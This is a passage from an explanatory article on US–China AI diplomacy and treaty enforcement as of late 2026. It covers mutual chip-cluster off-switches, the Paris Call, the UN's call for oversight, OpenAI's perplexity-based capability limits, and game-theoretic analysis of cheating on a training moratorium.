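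The same two problems affect a promise to stop training, which a later president could reverse. Scher and colleagues mention an arrangement that would be harder to reverse, in which the United States and China install switches in each other's large chip clusters so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches as a way to stabilise MAIM. A country that accepted such a switch would be trusting its rival not to use it during an unrelated crisis.

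### What diplomacy had produced by December 2026

None of the recent diplomacy has come close to an enforceable limit on training. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue, which could serve as the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. The plan starts with transparency and confidence-building because they accept that a full agreement lacks political support. But Trump has ruled out slowing down.

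On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

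Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His deadline falls in the same month as the G20 meeting where Burnham hopes to get his compact signed. A framework could give sanctions more legitimacy, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for sanctions over nuclear weapons, but only if it included a rule clear enough to tell when a country had broken it.

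OpenAI has come closest to proposing such a rule. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure the gap by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

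Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate four days later, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Another drawback of basing a threat on this measure is that outsiders cannot measure a model's perplexity without access to the model, whereas they can at least estimate its training compute. A shared limit would still reduce the fear of falling behind if the main rivals accepted it and someone verified compliance.

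### Would a great power accept penalties on itself?

Sceptics doubt that the United States or China would ever agree to be punished. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Trager and colleagues favour an agreement, but they also expect the leading AI powers to find it difficult to restrict themselves, and say these powers might treat inspectors as spies. Nuclear diplomacy mostly avoided this difficulty because the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

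Past treaties partly support the sceptics. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take collective measures against a violator and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. The United States and China have accepted these penalties in principle by joining, but both can veto any action by the Security Council. Scher and colleagues' draft gives them a similar veto.

However, great powers have accepted agreements in which cheating by one side frees the other to do the same. As Barnett notes, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Neither had to accept punishment by an outside body, since each could resume its build-up if the other cheated.

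The prisoner's dilemma scores show when this might work for AI. Suppose the two states get those scores each month for a year. If both hold back throughout, each gets 36. If one cheats for four months before the other notices, and both then race for eight, the cheater gets 4 × 4 + 8 × 2, or 32, which is less than it would have got by complying. If the cheating goes unnoticed for seven months, the cheater gets 38, which is more. Reciprocity therefore depends on quick detection, and it fails if a few months' head start gives the cheater a permanent advantage.

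Barnett is more hopeful than the sceptics about enforcement. He argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to punish violators. This is plausible, but it assumes that leaders are already convinced of the danger, and Trump's comments suggest that he is not.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates only four as reversible. One of the four is a lack of deterrence and enforcement, since a later government could start punishing violations that an earlier one ignored. But weak enforcement could meanwhile allow forbidden research to continue, and Barnett considers the resulting efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse.
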